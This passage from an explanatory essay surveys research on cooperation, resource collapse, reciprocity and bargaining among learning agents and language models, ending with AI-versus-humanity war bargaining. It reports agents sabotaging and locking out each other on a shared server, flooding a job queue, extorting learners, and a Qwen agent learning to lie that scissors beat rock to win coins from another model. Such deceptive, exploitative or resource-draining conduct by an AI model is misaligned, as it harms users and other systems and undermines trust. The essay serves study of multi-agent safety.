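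The apple supply recovered because agents in time-out can't harvest. Tagging forcibly kept the number of harvesters low enough for the supply to survive, much as a rota would limit the number of users on a shared pasture. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the tagging beam, the agents depleted the apples much more often.

Their measure of "peace" is the average number of agents in play at any moment:

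*P* = (*NT* − total steps that agents spend in time-out) / *T*

Here *N* is the number of agents and *T* the number of steps in a game. If twelve agents play for 1,000 steps and each gets tagged twice, they lose 600 steps between them, and *P* is 11.4 out of a possible 12. Peace in this sense rose while the agents were heading for collapse. It fell while the apples were recovering, because conflict caused the recovery.

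The benefits were uneven. In one test, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably there, while the other eleven stripped the rest of the map. In another test, all twelve could use it, and walls divided the map into regions. Where a region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard it could take most of the rewards for a long time. The agents' rewards did not penalise inequality.

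The agents also fought more than was useful. By late in training, an agent did better by tagging than by not tagging, whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to tag. But the average harvest was highest when seven of the agents didn't tag, so attacking rivals had become a social dilemma in its own right.

### Language models go fishing

The agents in these games could not talk. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which language models face a similar problem and can discuss it. Five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, but the stock collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. Other versions replace the lake with a pasture for sheep or a river that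 factories pollute.

The five agents can take a total of 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. The margin for error is small. If each takes 12 tons, 40 tons are left, which grow back to 80. If each takes 12 again, 20 tons are left, which grow back to 40. That is less than the 60 tons they would need to take 12 each in the third month.

Most of the fifteen models failed to keep any of the resources going for a full year. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53% of runs, while Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 47% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. All of these models are now well out of date, so the factors that changed the success rates matter more than the rates themselves.

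When agents couldn't talk to each other, the better models overused the resource by 22% more. Adding one sentence to each agent's memory, which stated how much everyone could take before stocks fell, made the resource last four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues conclude that most of the models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their actions. This fits another of their tests, in which no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time when it had to decide alone. But the added sentence both supplied a number that the models had trouble calculating and prompted them to ask what would happen if everyone did the same.

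GovSim's instructions avoided pushing the agents towards either greed or cooperation. In one variation, a newcomer joined four established GPT-4o agents. Its goal was to maximise its own profit, with no concern for the others. Survival fell from eight of 15 runs (53%) to five of 15 (33%), and the average agent's total catch nearly halved. In one of the better runs, the established agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

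### Does more reasoning help?

An experiment with a different social dilemma gave reason to doubt that models that reason more carefully do better, as they should if poor foresight ruins the lake. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the group. If all seven are in one group, each contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that gave it, so each agent does best by giving nothing.

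Before contributing, agents chose between a group without sanctions and a group whose members received 20 extra tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from its target. In the group with sanctions, full cooperation earned each agent 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Share of contributions at 5 or below |
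|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

O1 and o3 were OpenAI's early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Llama and GPT-4o answer directly. Llama contributed about as much as people did in the human experiment the game was based on, and almost always joined the group with sanctions. O1-mini joined that group only 28% of the time, and its contributions fell towards zero as the game went on.

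In one sample of its reasoning, o1-mini wrote that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff, since others were likely to keep contributing. In a sample from Llama, the model wrote that giving everything would increase the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. That is a mistake, leaving aside the possible rewards from other agents that Llama also mentioned. Some of the cooperation may have depended on this kind of miscalculation, in which case better reasoning would remove it.

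The results for reasoning models were mixed, though. O3-mini at medium effort tended to contribute a steady, moderate amount and never free-rode. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o1-preview only once because of the cost. The prompts also gave the models no goal, so the free-riding came from tendencies the models already had.

### Newer models under scarcity

Two experiments from 2026 vary scarcity directly. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Four copies of one model each manage an electricity user with a surplus by day and a shortage at night. They can store energy privately, give some to a shared reserve, cut their flexible demand or draw on the reserve. They are instructed to keep their own service running. The prompt includes a warning that heavy use can reduce what the reserve holds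 for everyone, but no instruction to protect it. The copies can't talk to each other or see what the others took.

The group needs 11 kilowatt-hours a night from the reserve. When the reserve could replace 13.75 or 11 per round, all three models kept it healthy. When it could replace at most 9.17, it ran effectively empty in 29 of 30 runs. Nearly all the resulting shortages came in the second half of the run and affected the same agents that had drained the reserve. Letting the models reason for longer helped Gemini a great deal but not the other two.

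Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish optimisers with a discount factor of 0.95 would preserve the reserve even under the worst scarcity, while those with a factor of 0.90 would drain it about as badly as the models did. So self-interest alone doesn't explain the collapse. In Gathering, patience led to aggression because a player could remove its rival. Players in the energy game can't remove each other, so a patient selfish agent protects the supply. The calculation is approximate, and it doesn't show that the models are impatient, because they might have misunderstood how the reserve recovers or planned badly.

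The rules also partly explain why the models behaved well when energy was plentiful. An agent could not request more energy than it still needed that night, whereas GovSim's lake has no such limit on how many fish an agent can take.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) used the lake scenario again, with eight models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each of five agents needed 7 units of fish per round and dropped out permanently if it couldn't cover a shortfall from savings. In some runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and then live under them. The laws could cap catches, move savings around or expel a member.

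When the lake could supply 50 units a round and the group needed 35, groups that could only talk got through all 12 rounds without starvation 52.5% of the time. Groups that also had laws did so 75% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple tests. When the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units, laws made almost no difference (0% without them and 2.5% with them).

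Twenty-eight units are exactly enough for four agents, so expelling one member early would have saved the rest. The agents often proposed this but rarely voted for it. Laws whose preview named the member to be expelled made up 17% of all proposals, and only 1.6% of those laws passed. Perolat's networks, by contrast, learned to shut rivals out.

The agents' reluctance to expel a member depended heavily on how the vote was presented. When Rehm replayed a vote on a single law in several versions, it passed 8% of the time if the preview named who would go, and 55% if the removal would only happen in a later round. The most effective measure that didn't rely on expulsion was adding a stock of 100 spare units to a common treasury. This raised survival to 27.5%, and in all but one of the surviving groups, the five agents stayed together and shared out the reserve. Extra reasoning also raised survival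 to 27.5%, but every surviving group had expelled somebody.

### Queues and servers

Lakes and orchards stand in for the resources that deployed agents share. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an organisation whose agents all draw on one daily allowance of API credits, which pay for calls to outside software. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this kind by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

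Each agent was trying to get its own jobs done, not to harm the others, so the crowding resembled that of a shared pasture. Anthropic attributes the crowding largely to the agents' similarity. Copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice, so they can all make a bad one at the same time. This evidence comes from a single run, and Anthropic does not state which model it used or how many agents took part.

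In another of Anthropic's tests, three copies of a Claude model were told to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language, and did not know about one another at first. With every model tested, agents sabotaged each other's work, and some locked the others out. But 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved.

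### What the rules allow

The outcomes of all these experiments depend on the actions that the designers made available.

| Setting | What agents can do to each other | How they can agree |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering and the apple commons | Knock a rival out for a time | No means |
| GovSim | Take too much | Discussion |
| Public goods game | Reward or punish, in one of the groups | No discussion |
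| Energy reserve | Take too much | No means |
| Lake with laws | Penalise or expel by vote | Discussion and binding laws |
| Job queue | Crowd the others out | No means |
| Shared server | Sabotage and lock-outs | Messages left on the server |

A player in Gathering can pick apples or shoot, but it can't offer to split the field. The aggression that Leibo and colleagues found is good evidence that private reward and scarcity lead to attacks when attacking works and deals are impossible. It is much weaker evidence about firms' agents, which can use prices and contracts. GovSim is biased towards peace because its agents can talk but can't sabotage each other's boats. Their peaceful discussions are therefore no evidence that they would leave a rival alone if they could stop it from fishing. Overuse is better supported than aggression, because it appeared whether or not agents could attack.

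The groups were also small, with two to twelve agents where the size is known, and in most of the language model tests all the agents were copies of one model. Copies may settle on a shared rule more easily than different models would, though the job queue shows that they can also fail together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that in a mixed group, an agent that holds back can lose out to those that don't. It also notes that people have kept shared resources going with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that grow with repeated offences. Most of these games had none of those measures.

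Unlike the small networks, the language models were guided only by instructions. Rehm's agents might have become less reluctant to expel each other if they had been trained on private reward, as in Piche and colleagues' games. None of these experiments trained a language model on its own reward in a setting where it could both attack rivals and make binding deals with them.

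## Reciprocity: when self-interested agents learn to cooperate

Agents that expect to meet again can escape a social dilemma even without binding deals. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns an agent a higher reward. Over many rounds, its partner can respond to a defection by defecting in return, so an agent that takes advantage of its partner now may lose the partner's cooperation later. A maximiser has to take that loss into account even if it gives no weight to the partner's interests.

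### When cooperation pays

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. Suppose an agent's partner follows a strategy known as Grim Trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting forever. If the agent always cooperates, its discounted total is

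3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ)

If it defects straight away, it gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, because the best reply to permanent defection is to defect as well:

5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Cooperating is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so the condition is

γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and defection about 5.7, so the agent defects.

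The discount factor can also stand for the chance of meeting again. If two agents value all rounds equally but each round has only a 40% chance of being followed by another, they face the same calculation as agents with a γ of 0.4. Reciprocity therefore offers little help in one-off disputes, where agents have to bargain instead.

Milder punishments deter defection only if agents are more patient. A tit-for-tat agent cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. The partner can defect once, cooperate during the retaliation, and return to mutual cooperation in the third round. It then gets 5 and 0 instead of 3 and 3, so it gains nothing by defecting only if 3 + 3γ ≥ 5, which means a discount factor of at least two thirds. The advantage of a milder punishment like this is that an agent that defects once by mistake can win back its partner's cooperation.

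The same threat can also sustain cooperation that harms others. Pricing algorithms, for example, can keep prices high for their customers by punishing each other's price cuts.

### Too many equilibria

The folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games, shows that the threat of punishment can sustain almost any pattern of play as a Nash equilibrium, if players are patient enough and each averages more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself an average payoff of 1 by always defecting. Permanent mutual cooperation gives each player more than that, so it qualifies.

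Some much less attractive arrangements qualify too. Suppose player A defects every second round while player B always cooperates. A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. If each threatens to defect forever after any departure from this pattern, and both have a discount factor above about 0.85, neither gains by departing. B does poorly under this pattern, but would get only 1 per round if both defected forever.

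Permanent defection by both players is also an equilibrium, however patient they are, because neither gains by cooperating alone. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that equilibria in such games can be arbitrarily bad, so reaching one does not guarantee a good outcome. The folk theorem shows that selfish agents can cooperate but gives no reason to expect that they will.

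Agents can also start with strategies from different equilibria. For example, two agents might both expect to play A's role, one defecting in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. The partner treats the first defection as a breach and defects forever, so both get about 1 per round. Either strategy would have worked with a partner that accepted B's role. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem, and even patient, intelligent agents still face it.

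### Why independent learners miss cooperation

Learning agents have a further difficulty, since they must find a good strategy by trial and error. Suppose two agents begin by choosing at random. Against a partner that cooperates half the time, an agent earns 1.5 on average by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Neither agent has learned to retaliate yet, so defecting goes unpunished and both learn to defect, which leaves no cooperation for retaliation to protect.

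Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) found this pattern in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Across 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners in the repeated game usually ended up defecting, even though the game had no fixed end.

Memory also matters, because an agent can't reward past cooperation it doesn't remember. Foerster and colleagues describe the players in Gathering, the apple game discussed earlier, as feedforward networks, which keep no record of earlier moments. Those players could hardly have learned to spare a rival that had spared them. Memory makes reciprocity possible, but permanent defection remains an equilibrium that learners can reach.

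Some independent learners do find their way out. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out when cooperation is stable among agents that each learn from their own reward. In their version of the dilemma, an agent can pay a cost *c* to give its partner a benefit *b*, and it remembers only the previous round. Two cooperative strategies can be stable:

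- Grim Trigger, if γ > *c*/*b*
- win-stay, lose-shift, if γ > *c*/(*b* − *c*)

An agent using win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects if they made different ones. If one player defects alone, both therefore defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. The defector saves *c* now and loses *b* − *c* one round later, which gives the condition above. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, the thresholds are 0.2 for Grim Trigger and 0.25 for win-stay, lose-shift.

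Geng and colleagues then simulated learners with a discount factor of 0.999 that started by always defecting, and these learners moved to win-stay, lose-shift. Grim Trigger was fragile because learners occasionally try other actions, and one such action ends cooperation for good. Chance seems to have helped the learners escape defection, since they updated their behaviour after small samples of play. In a related game, agents that used larger samples stayed stuck for longer.

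These results depend on the payoffs as well as on patience. With the payoffs used above (5, 3, 1 and 0), an agent that defects once gains 2, then loses 2 in the round of mutual defection that follows, so win-stay, lose-shift would not deter any agent with a discount factor below 1. Geng and colleagues also warn that learners can seem to cooperate only because they have explored too little. In a one-shot game, where defecting is always better, agents with optimistic starting estimates and little exploration mostly cooperated, but this effect vanished once they explored more.

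### A policy that switches

One remedy is to build reciprocity in. This is harder in a video game than in a payoff table, because no single button means "cooperate". Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, designed an agent that works out for itself what cooperation and defection look like:

1. Before the real game, the agent practises against a copy of itself under two reward schemes. When each copy's reward is the sum of both players' points, it learns a cooperative policy. When each copy receives only its own points, it learns a selfish one.
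2. In the real game, it starts with the cooperative policy. If the partner makes a move that this policy would not have made, the agent simulates how the game would continue with and without that move, and so estimates what the partner gained.
3. Once the partner's gains add up to more than a set threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained.
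4. The agent then goes back to cooperating.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in Coins, a game on a five-by-five board where coins of two colours appear. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The players' combined score is highest when each picks up only coins of their own colour.

| Strategy in Coins | Average score against itself | Score against a selfish player, compared with playing selfishly | What the partner gains by cooperating instead of being selfish |
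|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim Trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Switching policy | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Of the four policies, only the switching policy makes it in the partner's interest to cooperate. Grim Trigger did no better than pure selfishness because it treated any unexpected move, even a harmless one, as a defection. The switching agent reacts only when the partner has gained something, so it tolerates a partner that cooperates in a slightly different way.

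The switching policy also influenced partners that were still learning. A selfish learner that trained against a purely cooperative player learned to take its coins, but one that trained against the switching policy learned to cooperate, and both players ended up with more. In a modified version of the video game Pong, where the scorer gains 1 point and the other player loses 2, switching agents lost an average of 2 points against each other, while selfish agents lost 7.

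The result depended heavily on the designers' choices. They defined cooperation as the highest total score and gave the agent both players' rewards during practice. They also assumed it makes no difference which cooperative policy each player uses, so the method leaves out disputes over how to share the gains. Foerster and colleagues object to such methods because the reciprocity comes from the programmer instead of learning.

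### Learning that anticipates the other's learning

Foerster and colleagues' own method, known as LOLA, keeps each agent's objective private and changes how the agent learns. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define two agents' policies, and let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be their expected totals. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if its partner's policy were fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take a learning step of its own, and adjusts θ₁ to increase

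*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂*V*₂/∂θ₂

Here η is the size of the partner's step. If the steps are small, this adds a term proportional to the following product to the ordinary update:

(∂*V*₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²*V*₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first factor measures how much agent 1 gains when its partner's policy changes. The second measures how agent 1's policy affects the direction in which the partner learns. For example, if agent 1 retaliates more, defecting becomes less profitable for the partner. The partner then learns to cooperate more, which benefits agent 1. The extra term therefore encourages agent 1 to retaliate before retaliation has earned it any reward.

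In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, and neither agent would have gained by going back to ordinary learning. Foerster and colleagues also tried the method on repeated matching pennies, a zero-sum game with the same structure as the pursuer and evader example. The agents learned to choose at random, which is the equilibrium. This is good evidence that LOLA agents cooperate out of self-interest, since they don't cooperate when they have nothing to gain from it.

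But a LOLA agent assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022), a paper on this inconsistency, calls such agents "arrogant" because they expect to influence their partners without having to adapt in return. According to Piche and colleagues, LOLA is also impractical for language models because the computing resources it needs grow with the square of the number of parameters.

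Meulemans and colleagues avoid these calculations by having the agent maximise its total reward across a series of games against partners that learn between games. The agent remembers the whole series. Retaliation that lowers its reward in the first game can then raise its total reward if it makes the partner more cooperative in the fifth. Because real learners update on many parallel games at once, the method credits each action with its average effect on later games across the whole batch. Agents using this method learned to cooperate in standard social dilemmas and in a video game where cooperating takes a coordinated sequence of moves.

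### From extortion to cooperation

An agent that can steer its partner's learning could also exploit that partner. Its best strategy against an ordinary learner is extortion, which means rewarding cooperation just enough to sustain it while keeping most of the gains. Player A's arrangement with player B, worth 4 to one and 1.5 to the other, is an example.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that extortion can still lead to cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, they trained small sequence models, which base each move on the whole game so far. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen habits, such as cooperating 70% of the time after a mutual defection. The agents had to work out during each 100-round game which kind of opponent they faced.

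These agents learned to cooperate with each other. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting, and so did agents that knew from the start who their opponent was.

Weis and colleagues explained this by studying the process in stages. They first trained an agent only against the simple opponents, and it learned to identify each one and find the best reply within a single game. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it, since an agent that always adapts to its partner's behaviour will give in to pressure. Finally, they trained two extortionists against each other. The pressure from each made cooperation the better reply for the other, so both became more cooperative, first within each game and then in their learned policies.

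Weis and colleagues used ordinary independent learning as one of their two training methods. This suggests that earlier independent learners failed partly because they met too few kinds of partner. Weis and colleagues expect the same mechanism to work in large language models, which also adapt to what they read and train on varied material, but they tested it only in small networks playing the prisoner's dilemma. The middle stage of their experiment also shows that an agent that adapts readily can be exploited until it learns to push back.

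### Language models that reciprocate

Some language models reciprocate without special training. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) entered them in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 well-known strategies. They did about as well as the best of these, and in some cases better. They avoided defecting first, retaliated when provoked and were willing to forgive. When an opponent changed strategy halfway through a game, the models adjusted within a few rounds. However, their training data probably included a great deal about this game, so their success may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

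As described earlier, Piche and colleagues found that training on private reward destroys such habits. They also tested a remedy called Advantage Alignment, which needs far less computation than LOLA. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected, and training reinforces actions accordingly. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at time *t* with

*A*₁(*t*) + βγ × *A*₂(*t*) × *S*

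where *A*₂(*t*) is how much the action helped or hurt agent 2, β sets the strength of the extra term, and *S* is a discounted sum of agent 1's own earlier advantages. If agent 1 has been doing well, *S* is positive, and actions that help agent 2 become more probable. If it has been doing badly, *S* is negative, and those actions become less probable. The agent learns to return good treatment and bad.

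Piche and colleagues applied this to Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, its agents averaged 2.96 per round when they played each other, compared with 1.0 without the extra term. A harder test was Trust-and-Split, in which two players exchange messages and then divide coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and the roles change from round to round. Their combined score is highest if both are honest and each gives up the coins when the other values them more.

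| Pair in Trust-and-Split | First agent's average reward | Second agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two unconditional cooperators | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The greedy agents in the table learned from their own reward alone, and the cooperators learned from the sum of both players' rewards. Cooperators did best with each other but lost badly to greedy partners. Advantage Alignment agents gave up some of the joint gains for protection against exploitation. They also exploited partners that never retaliated, so they reciprocate only with partners that can retaliate.

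Piche and colleagues then trained a greedy Qwen agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, which was set to a low level of reasoning. A game of rock, paper, scissors decided which player valued the coins more, and the Qwen agent learned to claim that scissors beat rock. The larger model accepted this and gave up coins it should have kept. The same kind of training against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent produced cooperation, because cheating didn't increase the reward.

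The method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs broke down when Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3, a model from another family. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, which competing firms are unlikely to share. Prompting the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two bargaining games.

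Variety among partners helped less than the work of Weis and colleagues might suggest. Piche and colleagues trained each agent against older versions of itself, but without the extra term, every run still produced greedy agents. Older versions of one agent are probably much more alike than opponents with random habits.

### Mistakes and last rounds

Tit-for-tat works poorly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after that, and the cycle continues. They alternate between getting 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 each per round, when mutual cooperation would give each of them 3. Either player could end the cycle by cooperating after the other's defection, and would gain by doing so if its discount factor were above two thirds.

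Meulemans and colleagues call mutual tit-for-tat a Nash equilibrium, while Geng and colleagues say that it isn't an equilibrium for learners. They disagree because no strategy does better against tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat itself as long as nobody slips, but some do after a slip. Agents that explore therefore drift towards unconditional cooperation, which makes them easy to exploit.

Forgiving some defections helps agents sustain cooperation. When Geng and colleagues let agents learn which complete strategy to follow, the population moved from constant defection to tit-for-tat, then to a generous version that forgives about a quarter of defections. The mix of strategies kept changing, but the cooperation rate stayed close to 100%. Lerer and Peysakhovich's threshold also allows for mistakes, though a higher threshold lets a partner defect more without being punished.

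Cooperation can also break down when the players know which round is last. If both know the game ends after round 100, neither can punish a defection in that round, so both will defect. What they do in round 99 then can't affect round 100, so they will defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Yet Weis and colleagues found that their agents cooperated in games of exactly 100 rounds, which the researchers consider long enough for small networks to behave as if the game had no end. Piche and colleagues saw no difference between training on games of fixed and random length. More capable agents might well keep count and plan for the end, so hiding the last round or making it random is a sensible precaution.

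Agents that reason alike add another risk. Anthropic ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic gives no figures, but attributes the failure to the agents' similarity, as it did with the crowded job queue. One agent would have gained by defecting against a cooperator, but when every copy defects at once, there is no cooperator left to exploit, or to help the group recover.

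### Larger groups

With two players, retaliation hits the player that defected. In a group that shares one resource, it also hits everyone who cooperated. Geng and colleagues studied a public goods game in which the multiplier on contributions is *r*_A when the shared environment is healthy and *r*_B when it is degraded. Each defector raises the chance of degradation, and recovery takes the whole group's cooperation. Cooperating in both conditions is stable only if the group size *k* satisfies

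*k* < *r*_A + γ(*r*_A − *r*_B)

and γ(*r*_A − *r*_B) is at least 1. With the multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2 that they used, the limit is 4.4 even for an agent with a discount factor of almost 1. Groups of three or four can keep cooperating, but a group of five can't, however patient its members are. Unlike Grim Trigger, this kind of cooperation doesn't depend on recognising anyone, since the state of the environment provides the punishment.

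Having many separate partners also makes cooperation harder. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 learning agents in networks where each played the prisoner's dilemma separately with each neighbour. Agents saw only their opponent's last move. In randomly connected networks where agents averaged more than about six neighbours, most runs ended with every agent defecting. Agents cooperated more in sparser networks, where the paths between them were longer.

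Reputation could replace repeated meetings. Geng and colleagues find that if an agent knows a stranger's reputation with probability *q*, cooperating only with partners in good standing is stable when γ*q* > *c*/*b*. If the benefit *b* is 5, the cost *c* is 1 and the discount factor γ is close to 1, the agent needs to know the reputation only a little over 20% of the time.

Giving agents more information can also reduce cooperation. In a second experiment by Son and colleagues, agents chose their own partners. When agents could see each other's identities but only the latest move, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of interactions. The share rose above 50% when they could see five or ten past moves. Son and colleagues explain that identities helped defectors find partners that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. A longer record made it easier to tell what kind of player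 a partner was.

### Partners trained elsewhere

Most of these agents learned alongside the partners they later cooperated with. Agents from different companies may meet only after training, having learned incompatible standards for what counts as cooperation and how severely to punish a breach.

In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché treat cooperation as a problem for the two principals, who each choose a learning algorithm to act for them. They look for a pair of algorithms that neither principal would want to replace. They propose that the principals first agree on a welfare function, which scores outcomes for both of them together, for example by adding their payoffs. Each agent learns to maximise that score, and also learns a punishment policy that keeps its partner's reward low. If a statistical test suggests that the partner isn't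 following the agreed scheme, the agent punishes it for a limited time and then returns to cooperating.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such agents reached full cooperation. Against an ordinary selfish learner, one such agent detected the defection and both ended up defecting, which protects the agent but loses the joint gains. Clifton and Riché prove that the scheme is an equilibrium, under some technical conditions, if each agent can check whether the other is following the agreed algorithm. If the agents can't check this, they have to infer it from behaviour and can punish an honest partner by mistake.

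Agreeing on a welfare function also solves only part of the equilibrium selection problem. Several pairs of policies may achieve the same best score, and agents that pick from different pairs can still clash. The principals also have to agree on the function before their agents interact, which may take bargaining. Like the two agents choosing between Bach and Stravinsky, they may disagree about whether to favour the largest total or the most equal split.

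## Bargaining: why fighting is wasteful and why agents fight anyway

Retaliation deters only agents that expect to meet again, and many disputes happen once. Agents in such disputes can still bargain. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states ever go to war instead of bargaining, when war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Writers on AI have applied his answer to conflicts among AI systems and between AI systems and people.

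### A prize worth 100

Suppose agents A and B both claim a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, B has a 40% chance, and each spends 10 on the fight whatever happens. Their expected results from fighting are:

- A: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50
- B: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

These add up to only 80, because the fight uses up 20. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves B with between 30 and 50, so both do better than they would by fighting. If A takes 60, for example, each side gains 10.

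More generally, let the prize be worth *V*, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *c*_A and *c*_B be the costs of fighting. Both sides prefer a deal that gives A an amount *x* when

*pV* − *c*_A < *x* < *pV* + *c*_B

The width of this range is *c*_A + *c*_B, the total cost of the fight, and does not depend on *p*. If A is stronger, it can demand more, but the range is just as wide, so unequal strength is not in itself a reason to fight. The range exists even if the agents do not care about each other.

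In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein assumes that war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. If A's chance of winning is *p*, A needs a share of at least *p*(1 − *d*) to accept a deal, and B will concede up to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If each side is equally likely to win and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, any split that gives A between 40% and 60% is better for both than war.

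Such a deal need not be fair. If A holds 40 of the 100, it would rather fight than accept that share, but B would rather hand over another 10 or 15 than fight. B gives way because A could take more by force. Bargaining can therefore prevent violence while still rewarding the agent that is better at fighting.

Fearon asked why rational agents would ever fail to reach a deal that both prefer to fighting. He gave three possible reasons: they have private information, they cannot commit to a deal, or they cannot divide the prize.

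### Private information

In the example above, both sides know that A would win 60% of the time. Suppose instead that B is either strong or weak, and only B knows which. Fighting still costs each side 10.

| | A's chance of winning | A expects from fighting | B expects from fighting | Most that B will concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B is strong** | 40% | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| **B is weak** | 80% | 70 | 10 | 90 |

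A makes one final demand, and B accepts unless it would do better by fighting. If A demands 50, B accepts whether it is strong or weak. If A demands 90, a weak B accepts, but a strong B fights and A can expect only 30. When A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong, demanding 90 gives A 60 on average, so A demands 90 and they fight half the time. A expects more from demanding 90 than from demanding 50 whenever it puts the chance that B is weak above one third.

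Neither side has made a mistake, yet when B turns out to be strong, both would have preferred any split that gave A between 30 and 50 to fighting. B can't prevent the fight by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would make the same announcement. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton therefore attributes such fights to private information combined with an incentive not to disclose it.

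Fights can also start because the two sides disagree about the odds. If the prize is worth 100 and fighting costs each side 10, an A that puts its chance of winning at 75% will not accept less than 65, and a B that puts its own chance at 50% will not concede more than 60. At these costs, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120%.

Goldstein expects such disagreements to be especially common between AI systems and humanity. A capability test score cannot be converted into a chance of winning a war, and neither side has past wars of this kind to learn from. People may also assume that machines will always be docile. A human side certain of winning would expect 90 from a fight, so it would offer at most 10. An AI system would accept that offer only if it put its own chance of winning at 20% or less.

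His argument is weaker when AI systems face each other. Two copies of one model probably evaluate evidence in much the same way, so their estimates of the odds should differ less, though each may still have information the other lacks.

### Promises that agents cannot bind themselves to keep

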